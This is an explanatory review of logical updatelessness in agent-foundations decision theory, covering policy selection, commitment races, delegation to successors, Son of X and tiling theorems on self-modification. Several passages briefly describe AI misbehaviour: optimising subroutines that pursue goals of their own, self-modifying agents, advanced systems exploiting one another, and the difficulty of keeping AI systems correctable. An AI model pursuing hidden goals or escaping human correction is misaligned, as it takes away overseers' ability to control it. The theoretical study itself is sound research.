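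Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to find a method that respects human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that we don't think exist. One that updates too readily could miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse who reason as it does. These risks are a reason to care how f is set, but Demski's proposal makes the setting a matter of human judgement, and people disagree about whether to pay Omega at all.

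Nesov describes the same decision as a choice of how much to forget. An agent that forgets something becomes, in effect, a different agent that knows less, so choosing what to forget means choosing whose advice to follow. The agent should choose an adviser based on what the adviser is like, before seeing the advice. In the mugging, the agent that computes "even" and its counterpart that computes "odd" can coordinate by consulting the agent they both were before the calculation. But an adviser that knows too little can't work out a policy, or even understand what the agent wants. Nesov explains what the agent gains by consulting a shared earlier version of itself, but there are many such versions and he gives no rule for choosing one.

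### Averaging over similar problems

With average decision theory, which *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* introduced earlier in 2017, the agent doesn't have to choose when to commit. The theory places the problem in an infinite sequence of similar ones, and the agent looks for the strategy that does best on average. For the mugging, the problems might use consecutive digits of pi. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small tolerance ε. In each problem, it computes the average that every strategy would have earned so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another one's average is higher by more than ε.

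About half the digits are odd, so always paying averages $4,950 and always refusing averages $0. The agent knows each digit as it goes, but it judges strategies by their record over all the digits. One commenter described this as introducing artificial uncertainty, and the post's author compared it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. The tolerance ε has to be small compared with the stakes. If it is $5,000, an agent still refusing once the averages have settled will never switch.

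The method guarantees the agent a long-run average payoff at most ε below that of the best strategy on its list, provided two conditions hold. Each strategy's average payoff must converge, and the sequence of problems must be tail-dependent, meaning that two strategies that agree on every problem after some point have the same long-run average. Once every average varies by less than ε/2, no other strategy can gain a large enough lead to make the agent switch again, and because of tail-dependence, its earlier mistakes don't affect its long-run average. If a single early decision affects payoffs forever, the sequence isn't tail-dependent, and the agent ignores that effect when it chooses.

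The advice depends on which sequence the problem belongs to.

| Digits in the sequence | Average from paying | Average from refusing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Only the even ones | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Only the odd ones | $10,000 | $0 | Pay |

An agent that faces an even digit is in the same situation whether the sequence contains all the digits or only the even ones, but the advice is to pay in the first case and refuse in the second. If a share q of the digits is odd, paying averages 10,100q − 100 dollars, the same as the expected value for an agent whose prior probability of "odd" is q. The choice of sequence therefore has the same effect as the choice of a prior. The post suggests choosing the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to, and says that a universal sequence is unlikely to be found.

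The method also assumes that the agent can work out what would have happened if it had followed another strategy, which requires a theory of logical counterfactuals that nobody has. Policy selection instead learns the consequences of policies by trying them. It requires f but not an arbitrary sequence of muggings.

### Several agents choosing at once

When two agents predict each other, each tries to be later in logical time. Demski argues that this makes every game resemble a repeated one, even if it is played only once. An agent forecasts the outcome by looking at similar games that are small enough to work out, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and these games serve as a history. Agents could then cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

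Repeated games also have many bad outcomes. The folk theorem shows that almost any result is possible in them, including near-constant betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player is learning about the other while teaching the other what to expect, and Demski sees no clear way to combine the two aims. Repeating the whole repeated game doesn't help. If only the other player forgets the earlier rounds, you aren't starting again, and if you both forget them, you learn nothing.

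Demski guesses that two policy-selection agents might settle near a strategy where each cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects of the other. Two agents that both did this would push each other towards full cooperation. This agreement isn't stable, because either agent can gain by cooperating slightly less. A shrewd opponent could also hold out until the agent offered more. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) is more pessimistic, arguing that UDT doesn't provide the tools for coordination between agents and connecting this with UDT's trouble with logical uncertainty.

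In some games, being logically earlier is an advantage. In chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver who predicts the other's move and responds to it will swerve if the other is going straight. If the other driver foresees this, they go straight and win. A driver who commits to going straight before thinking about the opponent can't lose in this way. If that driver thinks the other will swerve with probability p, committing is worth 11p − 10, while waiting and then responding to a driver who has already committed is worth −1. Committing is therefore better when p is above 9/11, about 82 percent. If both drivers start at 90 percent, each expects −0.1 from committing, so both commit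 and get −10.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this pattern in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He argues that consequentialists will want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. By consequentialists he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their options. He says people who build AI systems that can modify themselves might set off such a race. He described his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, though a year later he thought the problem was among the most important to work on.

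Logical time makes these races worse, because an agent can learn about its opponent just by thinking. If it simulates the other driver, or even works through the incentives of the game, it may learn something that makes swerving look best. An updateless agent that foresees this has a reason to commit before thinking further, and so does its opponent.

In the 2024 post that described updateless agents as scared of information, Soto concluded from such cases that an agent can't fully get both the benefit of using a fact and the benefit of ignoring it. Learning a fact and letting one's actions depend on it helps in ordinary problems, while keeping one's actions independent of the fact helps in problems like the mugging and chicken. Learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't avoid the tradeoff. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already lost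 the strategic benefit, and if it doesn't, the agent has made the decision in ignorance.

Yudkowsky held that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He added that knowing something would hurt the agent only if another agent punished it for knowing and made itself worse off by doing so. As Soto restated the problem, updateless agents have to decide in advance which actions will depend on which facts, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

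Both are right about part of the problem. The logically updateless agent that faced a straight bet and a mugging over the same digit had both of Soto's benefits, because its prior described both problems correctly. The trade-off he describes appears when the prior is wrong or incomplete, and an agent that has just begun to think can't tell where its prior will fail. In 2024 Demski defended an "open-minded" form of UDT, in which an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't considered may revise its prior to include it and then choose its policy again.

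Soto thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. He takes Yudkowsky to expect that such systems will be clever enough to avoid commitment races. Soto replies that some tasks don't get easier with ability. Becoming stronger makes a Go program more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because more capable agents are also better at tricking each other.

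A commenter proposed that an agent facing a driver who always goes straight should sometimes go straight too, just often enough to make the driver regret the commitment. With the payoffs above, the committed driver's average falls below 0, the payoff when both swerve, once the agent goes straight more than one time in 11. At that rate the agent averages about 0.8 less per game than if it always swerved, but an opponent who foresees the policy has no reason to commit. Soto questioned why an agent that already knows the other driver is going straight would want to accept that loss. He also pointed out that the opponent might have its own idea of a fair outcome and a policy of punishing anyone who doesn't accept it.

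## Handing control to a successor that knows more

An agent that commits early relies on a later self to carry out the commitment. The later self has computed more and may see the commitment as a mistake. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this is why logical updatelessness is much harder than empirical updatelessness. He classed it as a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one to act for it.

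The empirically updateless agents in existing models are logically omniscient and learn only by observing, so they are as capable at the start as they will ever be. Such an agent can choose a table that gives an action for every observation, and its later selves only have to look up the right row. A logically updateless agent's later selves are more capable than it is, and it can't list an action for every result they might compute, so it chooses a program for them to run. Garrabrant concluded that an empirically updateless agent hands control to a simple policy that it understands, while a logically updateless agent has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand.

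He thought reflective stability requires a single centre of control that is simple enough for the agent to follow when it has done little thinking, and that the agent still follows much later, when it has become a powerful reasoner.

The size of the table can't be the whole difference, because ten yes-or-no observations and ten yes-or-no results of computation both give a table of 1,024 rows. In the mugging over a single digit, the agent understands its policy, which is just to pay when asked. Delegation becomes a problem when the agent doesn't know which calculations will matter or what situations it will meet. A successor told to bargain well with anyone it meets, using whatever it can prove, has far more freedom than one told to pay Omega on an even digit.

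### The comparison with people and AI systems

Garrabrant noted that in most cases of robust delegation the limited agent is a person and the powerful one is an AI system. People start in control because they design the system, but they may find it hard to keep that control. He grouped logical updatelessness with corrigibility (building systems that let people correct them), value learning (building systems that learn what people want) and informed oversight (judging the work of a system that knows more than its judges).

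| | Earlier and later self | People and an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the successor | The earlier self | The people who build the system |
| Who can reason further | The later self | The AI system, if it is capable enough |
| What they may disagree about | How much to weigh worlds that calculation has ruled out | Any goal |
| Whether the weaker party can step in later | No, because it has become the later self | Yes, if the system allows it |

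The comparison works well for knowledge and the order of events, but less well for goals. An earlier self can write down its utility function and pass it on unchanged. The later self's new weights may have the same effect as new goals, but the earlier self knows exactly what will change and why. People can't fully write down what they want, which is why value learning is a problem.

The comparison fails because an earlier self cannot step in later to correct its successor. People who dislike what an AI system is doing can try to change it or switch it off, and research on corrigibility studies how to keep that possible. In Appel's scheme a later self consults its earlier beliefs, but only because it is programmed to. A solution to logical updatelessness might therefore explain how a capable agent can keep acting on a judgement it made when it knew less, without showing people what goals to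 give a machine or how to correct it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a related danger inside a single agent. While solving a problem, an agent may start other optimising programs as subroutines, and these can become too powerful and pursue goals of their own. An agent that hands control to a program it doesn't understand takes this risk deliberately.

### Son of X

A trivial way to be logically updateless is to choose the best-looking successor program once and let it run. Decision theorists write "Son of X" for the agent that an agent using theory X would turn itself into. For example, an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) that expects to face Newcomb's problem will modify itself to one-box before the predictor examines it, so Son of CDT one-boxes.

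In 2016 Garrabrant argued that logical updatelessness and "Son of" are the same idea. An agent is a computation, so it can't ignore every computation when it chooses a policy. It can instead choose using a small computing budget and treat any result beyond that budget as an input to the policy. A policy that responds to such results is equivalent to a program that computes them and then acts, so the agent is choosing a program to run when it has more computing power. Any agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself makes the same choice.

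The handoff is stable because the original agent has already chosen the successor's program, which it took to be the best available. The successor may later rewrite itself, but only in ways that program provides for. The handoff is stable even if the program was a bad choice.

Garrabrant had two objections to Son of X, the agent that X would turn itself into. First, to predict what it would do, we have to work out what X would become and then how that new agent would act, and the new agent may be much harder to understand than X. Second, the idea lacks a motivation of its own, since anyone with good reasons to like Son of X would have described it in its own terms and not just as the successor of X.

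The successor also inherits the faults of X. Suppose a causal agent chooses its successor at 7 a.m., and the successor will face two Newcomb predictors at noon, one that decided at 6 a.m. whether to fill its box and one that will decide at 8 a.m. The agent can't influence the first decision, so by its own standards a successor that two-boxes there is worth $1,000 more. The second predictor will examine the successor, so the successor should one-box there. One participant in an online discussion thought the agent would choose a successor that one-boxes both times because that successor would gain more resources, but a causal agent counts only the gains that its choice at 7 a.m. causes.

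Something similar happens with mathematics. If X has computed the 10,000th digit of pi before it chooses a successor, the successor will refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging over that digit. It may still pay in muggings over digits that X hadn't computed.

Trusting X's ordinary decisions isn't a reason to trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X, because X makes that decision after very little thought and has to judge programs that can think much further than it can. A commenter asked why the opacity of Son of X should matter, since if we trust X's decisions we should trust this one, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. That argument would be good if X were an ideal reasoner.

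Dai raised the same difficulty about his own UDT2, which has to fix how long the initial process thinks. He also expected an arms race among AI builders, who would each have a reason to shorten that process so that their system commits first. Garrabrant planned to leave the amount of thinking adjustable and prove that the agent does well on distant problems if that amount is large enough. He said this wouldn't solve the problem but might let people analyse what a solution would give them. Demski's policy selection, which appeared the following year, has much the same form.

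Another commenter suggested that an agent's instances should share a fixed definition of their values but not a decision procedure. The instances would then cooperate as unrelated agents do, and none would have to hand control to another. But the values would have to make sense in worlds with different physical laws, and to agents that don't know which laws hold where they are. The commenter was "utterly confused" about how to define such values.

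### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

One can ask when an agent would be content to leave its later self unchanged, rather than which successor it should choose. Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if it would not want to modify the other even if it could. They call a property of an agent "tiling" if the agent has no motive to change it over time, so that it persists the way a tile repeats across a floor.

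Earlier work on this question used agents that act on proofs, and was limited by Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that tries to verify, before it rewrites itself, that its new version will prove only true theorems. It can't prove this even for the reasoning it already uses, because by Löb's theorem a system that proved all its own proofs reliable would prove everything. The machine can avoid the problem by using the new version only as a theorem-proving assistant that can't act. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues used this to look for simpler results about agents that maximise expected utility.

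Their results need a fairness assumption, because otherwise the world could punish agents for keeping their code. A problem that punishes agents for walking east is fair, since an agent can walk another way, but one that punishes them for being written in C++ is not. The formal version uses the effective policy, written eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour as π without self-modification.

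Suppose an agent can rewire itself in the morning, and its policy is to do so and thereby pay Omega at noon, when it would otherwise refuse. Its effective policy replaces the rewiring with an imitation, such as pretending to use a soldering iron on its circuits, and replaces "refuse" with "pay" at noon. Fairness requires that

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then EU(π₁) = EU(π₂).

This makes any self-modifying policy π worth the same as eff(π), so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the example, the rewired agent and the one that only pretends both expect $4,950 in a mugging with the usual stakes.

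Other work on self-modification relies on similar assumptions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes that an agent's utility and beliefs don't depend on how it modifies itself, and finds that the utility function then doesn't need to penalise self-modification. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps this assumption for agents with limited rationality that can choose a new policy at every step. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the argument that an agent won't modify itself also requires the agent to judge future scenarios by its current utility function, to predict how a modification would change its behaviour, and to have a reward function that doesn't endorse self-modification.

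Fairness is harder to accept when thinking takes time, as in the variant of Agent Simulates Predictor where the predictor runs the agent for only N steps.

Demski and colleagues are themselves dissatisfied with the theorem because of what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that a result about trust should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do and has to trust it based on more abstract facts about how it reasons. UDT 1.1 is like Garrabrant's agent that hands control to a table, because it settles everything in one calculation.

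### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

UDT 1.0 comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle because it chooses an action for one observation at a time while unsure what it will do on others. Demski and colleagues first show that it doesn't prefer to modify itself if it never gets stuck in a bad combination of choices. They assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of the policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. The game with the red and green buttons violates this assumption because an agent can get stuck pressing red.

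They find this theorem unsatisfying too, because the agent's trust in itself comes straight from the assumption that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces the rule with more detailed assumptions:

- a self-modifying action changes exactly one entry in the policy, never its own, and can't install another self-modification;
- such an action is worth the same as imitating it when the other entry already has its new value;
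- the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could dictate now;
- the later choice that looks best on its own is also the one that looks best together with the best earlier choice;
- the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will lead to.

The proof compares the value of rewiring with the value of acting normally.

1. Rewiring is worth the same as imitating it when the later entry already has the value that the rewiring would give it.
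2. This is worth no more than the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. The best pair is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action now and leaving the later choice to the later self.
4. The agent already expects its later self to choose in this way, so this is just the value it gives to the best ordinary action now. Rewiring is therefore never strictly better.

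The agent can be unsure which action its later self will take, so the theorem comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle. But the third assumption is still strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. If an agent could dictate a later answer that it values at $100, but expects its later search to make mistakes and earn only $97 on average, it would pay up to $3 to modify itself, and the theorem would not apply.

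The proof also relies on an agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues have a framework that permits this without contradiction, but no computer can carry it out. Demski and colleagues would like to relax the limits on self-modification, though they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

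### Agents that go on computing

All three theorems assume that actions are evaluated by a fixed prior and that the agent's calculations are exact, so they don't cover an agent that revises its beliefs after computing more digits of pi. Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about this case, and they recognise that a logical inductor's early beliefs are too arbitrary to serve as an ordinary prior.

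They want a poor prior to matter less when better information arrives. To show how this could work, they give Omega a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and let the agent watch some practice tosses. In this version, Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads.

Suppose the agent sees ten heads in a row, so the probability of another is 11/12. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, paying is worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, or about −$0.83, and the agent should refuse. Omega might instead set the probability of the prize equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, averaged over every series of practice tosses it might have seen. Ten heads come up one time in 11, so refusing after them would lower the probability of the prize by 1/11. Calculated before the practice tosses, that refusal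 would save about $0.83 on average but lose about $4.55, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it has seen.

So an updateless agent should use the practice tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning about the other case uses them. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of computation the same way. In the mugging over a large number that might be prime, quick tests for small factors would correspond to the practice tosses. The agent could run them and use the results if Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same tests. Then the agent would not have to decide how many tests to run before fixing its prior. But nobody has shown how to build a prior over mathematics that leads an agent to reason this way.

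It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues use the agent's whole state of belief, so a policy gives an action for every set of prices the inductor might reach. A sentence that lists all of today's prices is longer than any sentence the inductor has priced today, so the inductor has no probability for it.

Eisenstat proposed a remedy, Bayesian logical induction, which adds rules for these very long sentences. If tomorrow's list of prices is Q, then conditioning today's beliefs on that fact must give exactly the prices in Q. Today's price for a sentence φ must also be the average of its possible prices tomorrow:

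P_today(φ) = Σ_Q P_today(tomorrow's prices are Q) · Q(φ).

If "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today, for example, the agent might give equal probability to a price of $0 and a price of $1 tomorrow. This makes it possible to describe each day's change in prices as conditioning on evidence, which an ordinary inductor does not allow.

The rules also allow an agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Such an agent would give no weight to any state in which it has computed the digit, so it would have no basis for choosing what to do there. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the proposal as incomplete. They suggest adding rules that carry sensible beliefs over to long sentences, such as Soto's rule that anyone who believes a general claim should also believe its instances. They conjecture that some such set of rules would make a theorem possible. Demski and Soto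 had already built a version of UDT for inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a result about self-trust.

Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust*, grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of UDT might communicate (Demski's writing notes, 2025). The earlier theorems treated self-modifying actions separately and assumed that they always work. In the sequel, the agent assigns each action some probability of disrupting its computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. The new assumption is more realistic, since machines can be damaged by almost anything they do, but damage to a computation is a different problem from not yet knowing its result.

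An unsigned and undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to extend the main theorem to agents that keep learning. It concludes that if the agent's estimate of its later choice falls short by ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. In the example above, ε is $3. The draft also claims that for a suitable learning agent the average shortfall tends to zero. Its proofs need checking. Even if they are correct, a bound on the average may not be enough, because an agent that permanently rewires itself during an early mistake won't benefit from later improvement.

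Some self-trust results also apply to agents that condition on what they compute. Eisenstat showed that, under certain conditions, an agent using a logical inductor eventually trusts its own sequence of actions, for a fixed number of steps, over any other that an efficient program could produce. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* makes a similar argument for an agent that trusts its future beliefs, though its author was not certain that inductors have one of the properties the argument uses. These agents trust their later selves to act on better information, which the earlier self in the mugging wants to prevent.

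### The problem's place in agent foundations

In 2017, Garrabrant called logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory, because updatelessness was "basically the only way we know how to make a reflectively stable agent". *Embedded Agency* still listed it as an open problem two years later.

Demski has done much of the recent work. In spring 2025 he ran a project on self-trust with Norman Hsia, Hanna Gábor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov, and the group kept meeting weekly after it ended. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on tiling, he suggests that this work might help AI systems preserve safety properties when they modify themselves, help people learn when they can trust such systems, and help the systems learn not to interfere with human decisions.

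His emphasis has moved away from updatelessness. One undated description of his research from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, starts with an agent trusting itself and asks applicants to know UDT. In another, he says he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. He now represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other. This keeps the part of Garrabrant's comparison about people and machines, but both inductors update on what they learn, so it drops the requirement to act on an earlier state of ignorance.

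### Doubts about whether it matters

A commenter on Garrabrant's 2016 post asked researchers to spell out what a simple task-based AI system that uses causal decision theory would get wrong. The commenter accepted that a poor decision theory, or a prior that already contains too much mathematics, would do some harm. But they thought fixing these problems was much less urgent than making sure that AI systems search and generalise as people intend, which progress on decision theory wouldn't make easier. They also thought a better understanding of how to build task-based systems might make such questions obsolete.

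MIRI researchers have argued that anyone who can't say formally what the best decision is, even in theory, probably isn't ready to design methods for finding it in practice. That is a reason to study decision theory in general, but it doesn't show that this problem is urgent. Garrabrant's comparison would suggest that it is if a solution also helped people delegate to AI systems. But the comparison is weakest on what concerns people most about those systems, which is their goals and whether people can correct them.

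In 2024, Soto told the commenter who wanted a realistic example that he too would be happy to update on his own computations if every advanced AI system agreed not to exploit others for having learned mathematical facts. But he doubted that they would all agree, because they might start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs had time to converge. The commenter didn't see why the existence of some logically updateless agents should be a problem for the others.

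Soto's answer would be stronger with a worked example in which an agent that updates on its computations does badly against opponents it could plausibly meet. Chicken comes close, since a driver who works out that the opponent will go straight ends up swerving. But an updateless driver with a bad prior may crash, and the commenter worried that logical updatelessness would lead to such decisions. Agent simulates predictor is a better example for Soto, because the gain from ignoring the calculation comes in the actual world. It requires a weaker predictor that can still follow the agent's reasoning, and it is an open question how often advanced systems would meet one.

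Real agents may also never face the choice in this form. One participant in a related discussion agreed that an agent that always maximises expected value can be completely stable only if it keeps its current prior for ever. But they thought real agents were more like collections of heuristics produced by a selection process, which was very unlikely to make them completely updateless. People do have limited forms of updatelessness, such as wanting to punish wrongdoers even when punishment no longer does any good.
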